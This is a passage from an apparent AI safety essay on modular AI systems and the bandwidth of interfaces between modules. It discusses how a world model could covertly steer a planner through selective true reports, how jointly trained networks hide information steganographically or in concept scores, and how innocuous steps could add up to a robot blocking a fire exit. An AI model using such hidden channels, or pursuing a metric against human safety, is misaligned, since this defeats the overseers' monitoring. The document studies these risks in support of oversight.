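The argument now depends heavily on how much one module can do by itself. Dividing a system into perception, world model and planner gives prediction to the world model and choice to the planner, which holds little knowledge of its own. One module might still do both, because training that rewards accurate predictions could produce a route planner inside the world model. For example, predicting where the warehouse forklift will be in three seconds requires little more than its speed and direction, but predicting where it will be in two minutes requires working out where its driver is going and which route a sensible driver would take.

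Drexler accepts that language models trained on prediction learn world models that include how agents behave. *Role Architectures* also warns that a language model can model a human or a fictional AI and in effect become an agent. He regards present models as the worst case in one respect, because their training texts include many stories about AIs that seek power, and prompts can easily elicit such goals. His evidence is the behaviour of chatbots such as the "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing search. This does not show that a world model trained on warehouse images would develop anything similar, although it too would have to predict drivers.

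A narrow interface does little to stop a world model from steering the planner. Suppose the planner submits eight candidate routes, and the world model reports whether each one crosses the forklift's path. The world model can decide which route the robot takes by reporting a crossing on the other seven. Choosing one route in eight takes only 3 bits, so an interface too narrow to carry that choice would also be too narrow to carry the eight answers the planner needs.

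Drexler's general reply to worries about unexpected abilities is that abilities a task doesn't need use memory and computing time, so strong pressure for efficiency will remove them. A good translation system, for example, will never plan a vehicle's path. This is convincing for translation, but predicting what a driver will do includes planning a path. His claim allows for this case, since he says only that a system's unknown tasks will not both use a lot of resources and be irrelevant to its objectives.

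Drexler's suggestion of providing the ability externally fits the problem better. Engineers could let the world model call a separate route-finding program whenever it needs to predict a driver. If efficiency matters enough in training, the model should learn to use the program instead of developing its own, and each call would appear in the log. Drexler gives no experimental evidence for this, and the incentive could disappear if calling the program were slower than finding the route internally.

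To predict the driver, the world model's inner planner would have to plan for the driver's goals. If engineers train the world model only on what actually happens, a false report of a crossing counts as an error when the forklift turns out to be elsewhere, and training doesn't directly reward the model for steering the robot. Joint training removes this safeguard, because false reports can then reduce the robot's final error.

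Developers also have practical reasons to let modules adapt to one another. In the discussion of *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on splitting agents into separate parts, one participant points out that capable systems make plans to improve their own knowledge. A robot might drive round a shelf to see what is behind it, and whether the detour is worthwhile depends on what the robot is trying to do. This closely links knowledge and goals, though they need not be in the same module. The same participant expects freely combined parts to work less well than parts developed together, but finds it hard to say how much less. A developer under commercial pressure might develop the parts together without first measuring the difference.

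Drexler does not rely on keeping every module weak. He notes that dividing the labour in an open agency doesn't mean dividing the competence, and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any or all of the roles. Some critics conclude that a system split into parts will either be inadequate for hard tasks or contain one part capable enough to raise all the original problems. This seems too pessimistic for the warehouse, where a small world model of low opaque serial depth may predict forklifts well. But a designer has to establish this for each module from its size, training and tests, because it can't be inferred from the interface.

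### Readable steps towards an unwanted aim

Even if the argument were sound, a system with no hidden computation could still pursue an aim that nobody wants. Suppose the operator rates the warehouse robot by how many boxes it moves per hour, and the world model also predicts where people will walk. The log shows a query from the planner about why aisle 3 is slow, and the world model's reply that people often walk there. The planner then queries where they would walk if a pallet stood at the entrance. The world model predicts aisle 5, and the robot moves a pallet to the entrance of aisle 3. Every message is true, readable and of the right type, but together they amount to a plan to keep the staff out of an aisle that may contain the fire exit. Christiano's pair of innocent questions about what a user wants has the same structure.

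Drexler warned in 2015 that people could combine safe components into risky systems, and added in 2019 that some combinations of stable, well-optimised parts could behave in unexpected and troublesome ways. He argues that developers can learn which arrangements cause trouble and avoid them, and that this is inherently easier than controlling a single agent that modifies itself. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't show that developers will recognise a bad arrangement before it does damage.

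He also suggests watching which services a system calls on, which he describes as a kind of mind reading. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. A call to services for making neurotoxins that could be put in food might trigger a warning, even if nobody understood how any of the services worked. The method is promising where an unwanted aim needs unusual resources. It is less promising for the warehouse robot, which needs only a pallet and a few routine predictions.

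A checker that examines one message at a time would pass the whole exchange about aisle 3. Someone has to read the messages in sequence to see what they achieve together, and a readable log at least makes this possible. For example, a supervisor could search the day's log for pallets that the robot moved without an order. Training can make the problem worse. Training all the modules together on the final count of boxes would reinforce any chain of steps that raised the count, even if each step looked harmless, so there is a case for not training them this way.

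### The claim that survives

A weaker claim survives all these objections, because it concerns only what one module can transmit to another. Suppose that in each step the interface carries at most $w$ bits to the receiver and all side paths together carry at most $s$, and that the operator resets the modules after $T$ steps. With $X$ and $B$ as before, and $A$ now covering everything the receiver does until the reset,

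$$I(X;A\mid B)\le T(w+s).$$

In the warehouse example, suppose the camera module sends the planner a sorted list of 198 bits ten times a second, with a reset every minute, and the engineers have closed every side path from the camera module to the planner. Then at most 118,800 bits, or about 15 kilobytes, of information that only the camera module has can affect what the planner does in that minute. This limit holds however large or intelligent the modules are and whatever code they use.

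A limit on the bits passed between modules limits hidden computation only if the designer also has a limit on what each module can compute alone. That second limit may have to come from the module's size or its opaque serial depth. Even together, the two limits don't determine whether the robot's aim is acceptable. The limit on bits also doesn't depend on what the messages mean, so it still holds after joint training has turned "forklift" into a signal for a wet floor.

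## How training changes what an interface carries

A technician who reads the robot's log needs "forklift" to mean a forklift, and a limit on bits does not ensure that. Joint training favours messages that help the planner, whether or not they fit their declared meaning. Several experiments have measured how far messages depart from that meaning after such training.

### A confidence score that encodes weight

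The warehouse list has no field for a box's weight. Weight affects planning, because a heavy box slides off if the robot brakes hard, and the camera module can often estimate it from sagging cardboard. Suppose the engineers train the two modules jointly. Because training works by small changes, they let the confidence score be any number from 0 to 1 during training and round it to the four levels only afterwards.

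At first the robot drops heavy boxes. If the planner already drives a little more slowly when the score is low, a lower score for a heavy box would reduce the error. Training changes the camera module's weights so that sagging cardboard lowers the score. It also changes the planner's weights so that it brakes gently when a low score comes with the word "box", and each change makes the other more useful.

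The labelled photographs discourage the private code. Joint training usually minimises a sum such as $L_{\text{drive}}+\lambda L_{\text{label}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the labels count. With the usual measure of label error, a score of 0.95 for a real box gives a loss of $-\ln 0.95\approx0.05$, and a score of 0.80 gives 0.22. If gentler braking lowers $L_{\text{drive}}$ by more than $0.17\lambda$, training will adopt the code. Both scores still count as "box", so a test of how often the camera module names objects correctly would miss the code. If the cut-offs between levels are 50, 75 and 90%, the two scores fall in different levels, so rounding does not remove the code.

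The final error doesn't show which module was at fault. When the planner brakes badly after a perfect report from the camera module, joint training adjusts both modules and may move the camera module away from settings that were already right.

### Networks that must decide from named concepts

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in concept bottleneck models, networks that must first predict named concepts and then decide from those predictions alone. A model that identifies birds might predict "black wings" and "medium-sized" before it names the species. A person who sees that a concept is wrong can overwrite it and get a new answer.

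In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the first part learns its concepts, then stays fixed while the second part learns from its predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising a sum like the robot's. Joint training approaches sequential training as $\lambda$ grows. When $\lambda$ is zero, the model is an ordinary network with no concepts.

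Leakage is the information that the code keeps about the input beyond the concept. If $X$ is the input, $C$ the true concept and $Z$ the code that the first part sends, the leakage is

$$I(Z;X\mid C)=H(Z\mid C)-H(Z\mid X,C).$$

If the first part adds no randomness, the second term is zero, and the leakage is how much the code still varies once the concept is known. Suppose half the boxes are heavy, and the camera module scores every heavy box 0.80 and every light box 0.95. For someone who already knows that the object is a box, the score still carries 1 bit of information, which is whether the box is heavy or light.

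By this definition, even an accurate confidence score leaks information, because it falls when the photograph is blurred and the word "box" doesn't indicate blur. The warehouse list declares confidence as a separate field, so in that example only the weight is leaked. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a narrower measure, which counts only what the scores reveal about the final answer beyond what plain yes-or-no concepts reveal. This measure is easier to connect to the model's decisions, but it leaves out leaked information that a retrained receiver might use even though the current one doesn't.

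### Leakage without any incentive

The first evidence suggested that joint training led the interface to carry information beyond the concept, and that separate training seemed to prevent this. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models with a single concept each. The jointly trained model predicted the answer better than the true concept would allow, while the independently and sequentially trained models did about as well as the true concept.

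Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues then found leakage in sequential training too (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021). They used pictures of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with every four and five removed. They trained a first network to give each picture two scores, one for whether the digit was a four and one for whether it was a five. The right answer was always no, so the true labels carried no information about whether a digit was odd. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd from even using only the two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

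The scores were informative because a network's confidence depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Some digits look slightly more like a four than others, and the score preserves that difference. Training did not reward the first network for sending this information, but the second network learned to use it.

Extra information can get through by accident, but joint training also rewards it. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the task was to say whether at least two of them were true. A model that knows only two of the concepts can be right at most 75% of the time, since it is certain when they agree and has to guess when they differ. The experiment gave a jointly trained model labels for two concepts and an interface of only two scores. When the labels had little weight in the training loss, the model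 was right more than 90% of the time, so the two scores must also have carried information about the third concept.

Yes-or-no values leak much less than scores, since each holds at most 1 bit. Mahinpei and colleagues measured the difference with meaningless concepts, each made by splitting the set of possible images in two at random. With 10 such concepts, a network could tell odd digits from even ones 73% of the time from yes-or-no values and 83% from scores. With 100, the figures were 78% and 92%. They conclude that yes-or-no values leak too, but correct yes-or-no labels have no leakage in the sense of $I(Z;X\mid C)$, however many there are. Their experiment does show that a long enough list of harmless-looking fields can describe most of the picture. Yes-or-no values leak in the strict sense when the sender's mistakes follow a pattern, as when the camera module reports a forklift wherever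 the floor is wet.

### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training doesn't enforce a bottleneck. It requires each part of the code to be sufficient for predicting its concept, but doesn't prevent that part from carrying other information. In the worst case, one part could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective.

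Their remedy adds a third term to the sum. Alongside the task and the concepts, training now penalises any part of the code that someone could not have predicted from the concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is $+3$ for yes and $-3$ for no. The model adds random noise of fixed size 1 to each code, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between the code and its target. Averaged over the data, the penalty

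$$\mathbb E\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z\mid c)\bigr)\bigr]$$

is an upper limit on the leakage. If the codes typically miss their targets by half a unit, for example, each leaks at most 0.18 bits on average, provided the noise stays on when the model is in use.

To test the remedy, Almudévar and colleagues trained models on five sets of pictures and deliberately left some relevant factors out of the concepts. They then measured how much the code reduced the uncertainty about these withheld factors, beyond what the concepts already revealed:

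| Pictures | Uncertainty removed, standard model | Uncertainty removed, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, standard model | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
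| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The large drop in accuracy on the first two sets shows how much the standard models had depended on leakage. Two variants that decide from yes-or-no concepts also scored only 24.2% on MPI3D, so most of the standard model's 99.9% came from information outside its declared concepts. The codes inside these two variants leaked about as much as the standard model's, but Almudévar and colleagues measured this leakage before the conversion to yes or no. The models with the penalty still recognised the concepts almost as well as the others.

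The standard models also kept information irrelevant to the task. In each of the two sets of simple objects, Almudévar and colleagues left one factor out of the task, but the standard codes still removed 7.4% and 20.6% of the uncertainty about it. Even the weakest penalty reduced this to zero, presumably because dropping the information did not hurt performance on the task.

The penalty worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where even its strongest setting removed hardly any of the leakage. An engineer who adds the penalty therefore still has to measure how much leakage remains. That measurement relies on small networks trained to find the withheld factors, so a zero means only that these networks found nothing. The warehouse robot's engineers would also have to think to test for weight.

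### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes "benign leakage", in which the code should keep information that the task needs and the concepts lack, but separate it from the part that a person overwrites when correcting a concept. To encourage this, training repeatedly inserts the true concepts into the code and penalises any errors that remain in the final answer.

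In Espinosa Zarlenga's main example, a model identifies birds from 22 named concepts and 500 extra numbers with no assigned meaning. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that used only the concepts, and it predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections by a person improved its answers. He also compared the five inputs that counted most towards each species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two independently trained models did. Without the extra training term, they shared 2.0.

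This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly. It is much weaker evidence against hidden computation, since 500 numbers of 16 bits each hold 8,000 bits and nobody knows what the numbers mean. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its answers either, but a log of that model's concepts contains everything the decision depended on, unlike a log of the 22 concepts in his model. His design is still better than hiding the same information inside the concept scores, because engineers can count, limit or switch off the extra numbers.

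### A street map that stores a photograph

An older experiment shows what two jointly trained networks can do when the message between them only has to look right. CycleGAN learns to turn one kind of picture into another without matched pairs of examples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, and the other turns the map back into a photograph. They are trained so that the resulting photograph matches the original and a third network, which learns to tell generated maps from real ones, classifies the map as real.

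The second aim should be impossible to achieve exactly, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Yet the returned photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, although the roof looked plain grey on the map. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern across areas that had looked empty.

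They then damaged the maps to find out where the information was. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to see, ruined the returned photograph, and so did ordinary JPEG compression. Smooth noise, which varies only slowly across the picture, did little harm. The second network therefore relied mostly on the faint pattern and little on the streets and buildings that a person would read. Chu and colleagues could also make it produce a photograph of their choice by adding an invisible pattern to almost any map. The pattern needed became fainter as training went on, which suggests that the second network was becoming more sensitive to the first network's code.

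The map is a typed interface with a lot of spare capacity. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels can hold about 1.6 million bits, and the third network checks only whether the picture resembles a map. The paper suggests giving the networks a fourth image channel, beside red, green and blue, so that they don't need to hide anything in the visible picture. Mahinpei and colleagues later tried something similar with their three concepts by adding a spare number for the missing one. The spare number did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the two named scores still carried some information about it. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey of methods for hiding messages in pictures, describes a scheme that uses the effect on purpose. It is built on CycleGAN and hides data that a separately trained extractor recovers.

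Compressing each map before passing it on would have destroyed the code that Chu and colleagues found, much as sorting the warehouse list removes messages hidden in its order. Compression is less certain to work if it is already in place during training, because the networks could then learn a code that survives it.

### English between two translators

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, tested an interface that carries ordinary language. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Each first learned its half of the task from transcripts of talks. The researchers then trained the two together on photo captions and scored them only on the German. They had reference translations in all three languages, so they could measure how good the intermediate English remained. They used BLEU, which measures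 how much a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the" and then repeated "table" several times. The second network still produced a nearly correct German sentence from it. One pair of networks came to use "punk" for "child", doing so in 15 of the 35 captions whose reference contained "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the networks must have developed this usage during joint training.

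No error signal passed through the English words in this experiment. The first network tried out messages and was rewarded according to the probability the second network assigned to the correct German. Blocking the error signal at an interface is therefore not enough to preserve the meaning of the messages if the sender still learns from the joint result.

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of holding the language in place:

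| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither network trained further | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, rewarded for plausible English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, rewarded for plausible English that fits the photograph | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Freezing the first network kept its English intact and still produced about three quarters of the improvement in German that unconstrained training gave. The reward for plausible English came from a language model trained on encyclopedia articles. It depends on form, not meaning, so a fluent sentence about something else would still score well. The setup in the last row adds a network that checks whether the English fits the photograph, and with both constraints Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk". When the language model was trained on captions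 instead, the English reached 26.2, close to where it started.

Here the constraints also improved the German, whereas the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues made task performance worse. This is probably because English has words for nearly everything in a caption, while their concepts left out things the task needed. The gains also came from small networks and short sentences about pictures. The second constraint would need another way to check meaning for subjects that can't be photographed, such as plans. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017), an earlier study of two networks talking about objects in pictures, tried to prevent drift by adjusting the reward. This made the dialogue easier to interpret, but drift remained the method's main problem.

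### Write-protected symbols

Joint training can also leave an interface nearly empty. Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, studied a world model that turns each view of its surroundings into one of 64 symbols. A simple program stood in for a language system and supplied labels such as "red cube", 70% of which were correct. When Fang let the error in predicting these labels pass back into the layer that chooses the symbols, that layer ended up using about 2 of the 64 symbols in four of five runs, so an interface that could carry 6 bits carried about 1.

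Fang tried five changes to prevent this, including slower training and a reward for variety. Four of them kept between 4 and 17 symbols in use, but label accuracy never exceeded 9.4% with any of the five, compared with 2.8% for guessing. Fang concludes that error signals from language can't safely enter a layer of discrete symbols, and that no tuning will change this.

The proposed fix has three parts:

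- The layer that chooses the symbols is fixed at random before training, and no error signal from language may change it or the network that feeds it.
- A table counts how often each symbol appears together with each label. If symbol 17 mostly appears with "red cube", that becomes its meaning.
- When several labels pile up on one symbol, a clustering program splits it.

The table's labels were correct for 97.2% of 36 objects with all three parts, and for 22.2% without the splitting. In 32 further runs with three different vision networks, the symbols never collapsed, and the labels were correct 79 to 100% of the time.

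The table of counts is useful for oversight because it shows a technician how firmly each symbol is tied to its label, but it doesn't stop leakage. In the tabletop runs with a simulated robot arm, the system used about 18 symbols for at most 12 kinds of object, so some symbols must have distinguished things that the labels did not, such as where the object lay.

Fang's general claim goes well beyond the evidence. The worlds were small grids and one simulated tabletop, with 6 to 12 kinds of object in most runs, and the teacher was a script. The failures all involve one method of passing error signals through a choice between symbols, with five runs for each setting. The Dreamer agents also learn discrete codes from error signals that pass through them, and those codes evidently carry enough information to play Atari games well. Dreamer's error signals come from images and rewards, not labels,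 so its success doesn't refute the narrower claim about language. But it does make it unlikely that discrete symbols themselves cause the failures. The paper shows more convincingly that a fixed code and a table of counts can be enough for simple naming.

### What each remedy lets through

The experiments so far involve four main ways of keeping training from changing the messages, and each leaves something open.

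| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train the receiver on true labels, separately from the sender | Either module adapting to the other | Scores still contain extra information, which a receiver trained later could use |
| Freeze the sender, then train the receiver on its messages | New private meanings such as "punk" | The receiver can exploit information that is there by accident, as with the odd and even digits |
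| Block the error signal while both modules go on learning | Direct changes to the sender from the receiver's errors | A shared reward can still change the sender's messages |
| Penalise information beyond the concept | On average, both deliberate and accidental leakage | The penalty may fail on complex images, and a low average can hide rare messages |

Fully separate training gives the cleanest interface, but the receiver never learns the sender's typical mistakes. A planner trained on perfect lists will treat every entry as correct, even for pallets, which the camera module often confuses with boxes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the lower performance of this approach to the two parts being unable to communicate during training. But human corrections to concepts generally help most in independently trained models, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention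 Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), because the second part was trained on true concepts and corrections give it the same kind of input. On one set of skin images, corrections made the sequential and joint models worse.

Engineers can combine the remedies. For the warehouse robot, they could train the camera module on labelled photographs, freeze it, have an ordinary program sort and round its lists, and only then train the planner on them. The planner would learn which entries are unreliable, and no new private code could develop. The planner might still learn that the camera module reports slightly lower confidence for heavy boxes, and adjust its braking accordingly. The confidence field would then leak some information about weight, but only as much as this accidental correlation carries, and never more than the field's 2 bits. These limits hold only until someone retrains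 the camera module on the robot's results.

### The pull towards joint training

Some alignment researchers doubt that developers will keep modules separate, because mixing them is much more efficient. If a robot's world model has to serve every possible goal, it must represent distinctions that the robot will never need. If training lets the robot's goals influence the model's categories, the model can leave out most of these distinctions, but the categories then encode part of what the robot is trying to achieve. A planner trained on final results also builds some of the goal into how it plans. These researchers expect systems that still look modular but have blurred boundaries between modules.

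The gain from joint training varies widely. On one task, Koh and colleagues reported an error of 0.199 with joint training and 0.240 with independent training. On the other, the errors were 0.418 and 0.435. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes a tradeoff in which joint training predicts more accurately and sequential training learns more robust concepts. In a simulated kitchen where several agents cook together, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found about the same reward whether or not the error signal could pass back through the concepts. The similar rewards suggest that leaking would have gained the agents little, but they don't prove that the joint version leaked nothing.

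Training is most likely to put undeclared information into the messages when the declared fields lack something the task needs. The robot's engineers could reduce this tendency by adding a weight field to the list, with four classes and 2 bits per entry, so that the camera module can report a heavy box openly. They would still have to check the other fields afterwards, because even when Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model labels for all three concepts, each score still revealed something about the other two.

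## What narrowness costs in performance

Adding a weight field to the warehouse list would widen a full list by 20 bits, and the robot might drop fewer heavy boxes. A field of the same size for each box's colour could improve nothing. The performance gained from extra bits therefore depends on what they encode. For any given task, however, information theory defines the best performance a sender and receiver could achieve at each width.

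### The curve of performance against width

Suppose the planner needs the distance to the nearest object, which may be anything from 0 to 50 metres. Without a message, it can use an estimate of 25 metres, which may be wrong by up to 25. With one bit, the camera module can indicate whether the object is in the nearer or farther half of that range, which reduces the largest error to 12.5 metres. Each further bit halves the error again, to about 3 metres with three bits and 5 centimetres with nine, so the first three bits remove almost 22 of the original 25 metres.

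Rate-distortion theory gives this kind of curve for any source of messages and any measure of error. A distortion function $d(x,\tilde x)$ states the cost of receiving $\tilde x$ when the truth is $x$. The rate-distortion function is the least information that keeps the average cost at or below $D$:

$$R(D)=\min_{p(\tilde x\mid x):\;\mathbb E[d(x,\tilde x)]\le D} I(X;\tilde X).$$

Read in the other direction, the curve gives the lowest average loss achievable at each width, which never rises as the width grows. Codes can come close to this minimum by encoding many messages together, but a camera module that has to send every list immediately can't do that, so it may need somewhat more bits.

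Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that the theory leaves the designer to choose the distortion function, and that this choice decides which features of the signal count. A transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the sound and keeps all the words, but it is little help in recognising the speaker. They propose naming a second variable $Y$ that the message should be informative about, and then choosing the code that minimises

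$$I(\tilde X;X)-\beta\,I(\tilde X;Y).$$

The first term measures how many bits the message keeps about the input, and the second favors keeping bits that are informative about $Y$. $\beta$ sets the weight given to each of those relevant bits. At $\beta=0$ the best code sends the same message for every input, and as $\beta$ grows the code becomes more detailed.

In the warehouse, $Y$ could be whether the forklift will block the route. Suppose the forklift is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and equally likely to be parked or moving. It blocks the route with probability 0.9 if it is moving and 0.1 if it is parked, whichever side it is on. Describing the scene in full takes 2 bits and gives the planner 0.53 bits about $Y$. A single bit for "parked or moving" gives the same 0.53 bits, and a single bit for "left or right" gives none. With $\beta=4$, the objective is $-0.1$ for the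 full description, $-1.1$ for the useful bit and $+1$ for the useless one. By this measure, sending the useless bit is worse than sending nothing, which gives 0.

Tishby and colleagues also derive the form of the best code. It assigns an input $x$ to a message $\tilde x$ with probability

$$p(\tilde x\mid x)\propto p(\tilde x)\,\exp\bigl(-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid\tilde x)]\bigr),$$

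where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Scenes that imply similar things about $Y$ therefore tend to share a message, however different they look.

### What the decision requires

A bit can be informative about $Y$ without helping the planner. If the planner stops the robot whenever the chance of a blocked route exceeds 5%, it will stop in all four scenes, so knowing whether the forklift is parked doesn't affect its decision. For a planner with a threshold of 50%, that bit would determine whether the robot stops.

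Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measure an interface by the decisions it allows. In their experiments, a controller decides whether a language model should answer a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller sees only a few on/off features taken from the model's latent vectors. Li and Shen compare four average losses, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst:

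- $R_{\text{full}}$, for the best controller that sees the whole situation, including the policy in force and the evidence;
- $R^*$, for the best controller that sees only the message;
- $R_{\mathcal D}$, for the best controller of a permitted kind, such as one that can only add up weighted features;
- $\hat R$, for the controller that training actually produced.

The total shortfall then splits into three parts:

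$$\hat R-R_{\text{full}}=\underbrace{(R^*-R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{\mathcal D}-R^*)}_{\text{accessibility gap}}+\underbrace{(\hat R-R_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{fitting gap}}.$$

Only the information gap is a loss caused by the interface. If it is zero, the interface is "decision-sufficient", and any remaining loss comes from the receiver. The accessibility gap resembles the example of the lamp with two switches, where the message contained the answer but the planner couldn't work it out.

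On 96 situations, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the language model and an automatic evaluator scoring the responses, Li and Shen obtained these losses:

| Features the controller sees | Full situation | Best use of the message | Best permitted rule | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (from layer 17) | 0.338 | 0.494 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| 16 (from layer 19) | 0.338 | 0.398 | 0.444 | 0.466 |

The information gap makes up about three quarters of the shortfall with two features, so a better controller would help little. With 16 features, it makes up less than half. The rows differ in which layers of the model the features come from, as well as in width.

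The controller chooses among three responses, so two bits would be enough to identify the best one every time. Sixteen on/off features still lose 0.060, so Li and Shen conclude that the encoding matters as well as the number of bits. Their comparison doesn't show where the information was lost. The model's latent vectors may have lacked it, or it may have disappeared in the conversion to features, the choice of 16 of them, or the reduction of each to on or off. But an encoder that sends the name of the best response has already made the decision. If the warehouse engineers narrowed the list to a single instruction, such as "stop" or "go", the camera module would have to do the planning, and the log would contain none of the reasons for the instruction.

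People rated the responses of a second model, SmolLM2. On 96 situations from policy areas that Li and Shen had not used to select the features, a controller that could read two features and the policy still had an information gap of 0.117 with one feature set and 0.108 with another. In one example, a request for a letter asking for an accessible meeting and a referral produced the same pair of features as a request for fabricated supporting documents. The best controller with full information would help with the first and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05. A controller that can't tell them apart does best to refuse both, for a loss of 0.31. Li and Shen picked this pair afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often such confusions happen.

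Li and Shen also show that engineers can't find every harmful confusion by comparing situations two at a time. Suppose a warehouse has three aisles, and exactly one is blocked. For any two of the three possible scenes, some aisle is open in both, so one message can safely cover both. But no aisle is open in all three, so a planner that gets the same message for all three must risk driving into a blocked aisle. One bit is enough to avoid this ("aisle 1 is open" or "aisle 1 is blocked, use aisle 2"), although naming the blocked aisle would take 1.58 bits. Li and Shen built a test case like this from made-up losses. They also searched their written scenarios for a natural example, but the candidate they found did not hold up in further checks.

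An ideal encoder would need only three different messages for the controller to give the best response in each of the 96 human-rated situations. If the controller may do up to 0.30 worse than the best response in any situation, two messages are enough, and at 0.40 it needs none. These figures depend on noisy ratings of responses that the model had already given. The human and automatic scores also agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.38, so the evidence that the gaps exist is stronger than the evidence for their size.

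### A width below which control fails

In the examples so far, narrowing the message makes decisions somewhat worse. But if a system's errors grow by themselves, no controller can keep them within any bound when the message is narrower than a certain width.

Suppose an error triples at every step unless the planner corrects it, and random disturbances add at most 1 centimetre each time. If the planner knows that the error is somewhere within $C$ of zero, a message with $M$ possible values can narrow this range to one $M$-th of its width. The planner corrects for the middle of the narrower range. What remains is at most $C/M$ before the error grows again, so for a growth factor $a$ and disturbances of at most $B$, the next bound is

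$$C'=\frac aM\,C+B.$$

If $M$ is larger than $a$, the bound settles at $B/(1-a/M)$. If not, it grows for ever. With $a=3$ and $B=1$ centimetre, the results are:

| Possible messages | Bits per step | Largest lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.58 | Grows without limit |
| 4 | 2 | 4 cm |
| 8 | 3 | 1.6 cm |
| 16 | 4 | 1.2 cm |
| 256 | 8 | 1.01 cm |

The last four bits remove about 2 millimetres, while the planner can control the system with four messages but not with three.

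The data-rate theorem generalises this result. A linear system has directions in which each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor $\lambda$, called an eigenvalue. A controller can stabilise the system only if the channel carries more bits per step than

$$\sum_{i:\,|\lambda_i|\ge1}\log_2|\lambda_i|.$$

Errors in the other directions shrink on their own and need no bits. A system with one error that triples and another that grows by half at each step needs more than $1.58+0.58\approx2.17$ bits per step. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with proving the condition for systems with several such directions and bounded disturbances. Nair and Evans showed that the same condition is also necessary and sufficient for keeping the average squared error finite when disturbances are unbounded.

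The theorem concerns an average rate, so a real channel may need slightly more. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that if every message must come from one fixed set, the smallest sufficient set has $\lfloor a\rfloor+1$ members, where the brackets mean rounding down. An error that triples at each step therefore needs four messages, or 2 bits. One that grows by less than a factor of two needs a single bit, even if very large disturbances occasionally occur. The bit usually gives the sign of the error, but at fixed intervals the sender uses it to report whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the error again.

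Kostina and Hassibi also derive the whole curve. For a single error with bell-shaped disturbances of variance $\sigma^2$, keeping the average squared error at $b$ takes at least

$$\log_2|a|+\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{b-\sigma^2}\right)$$

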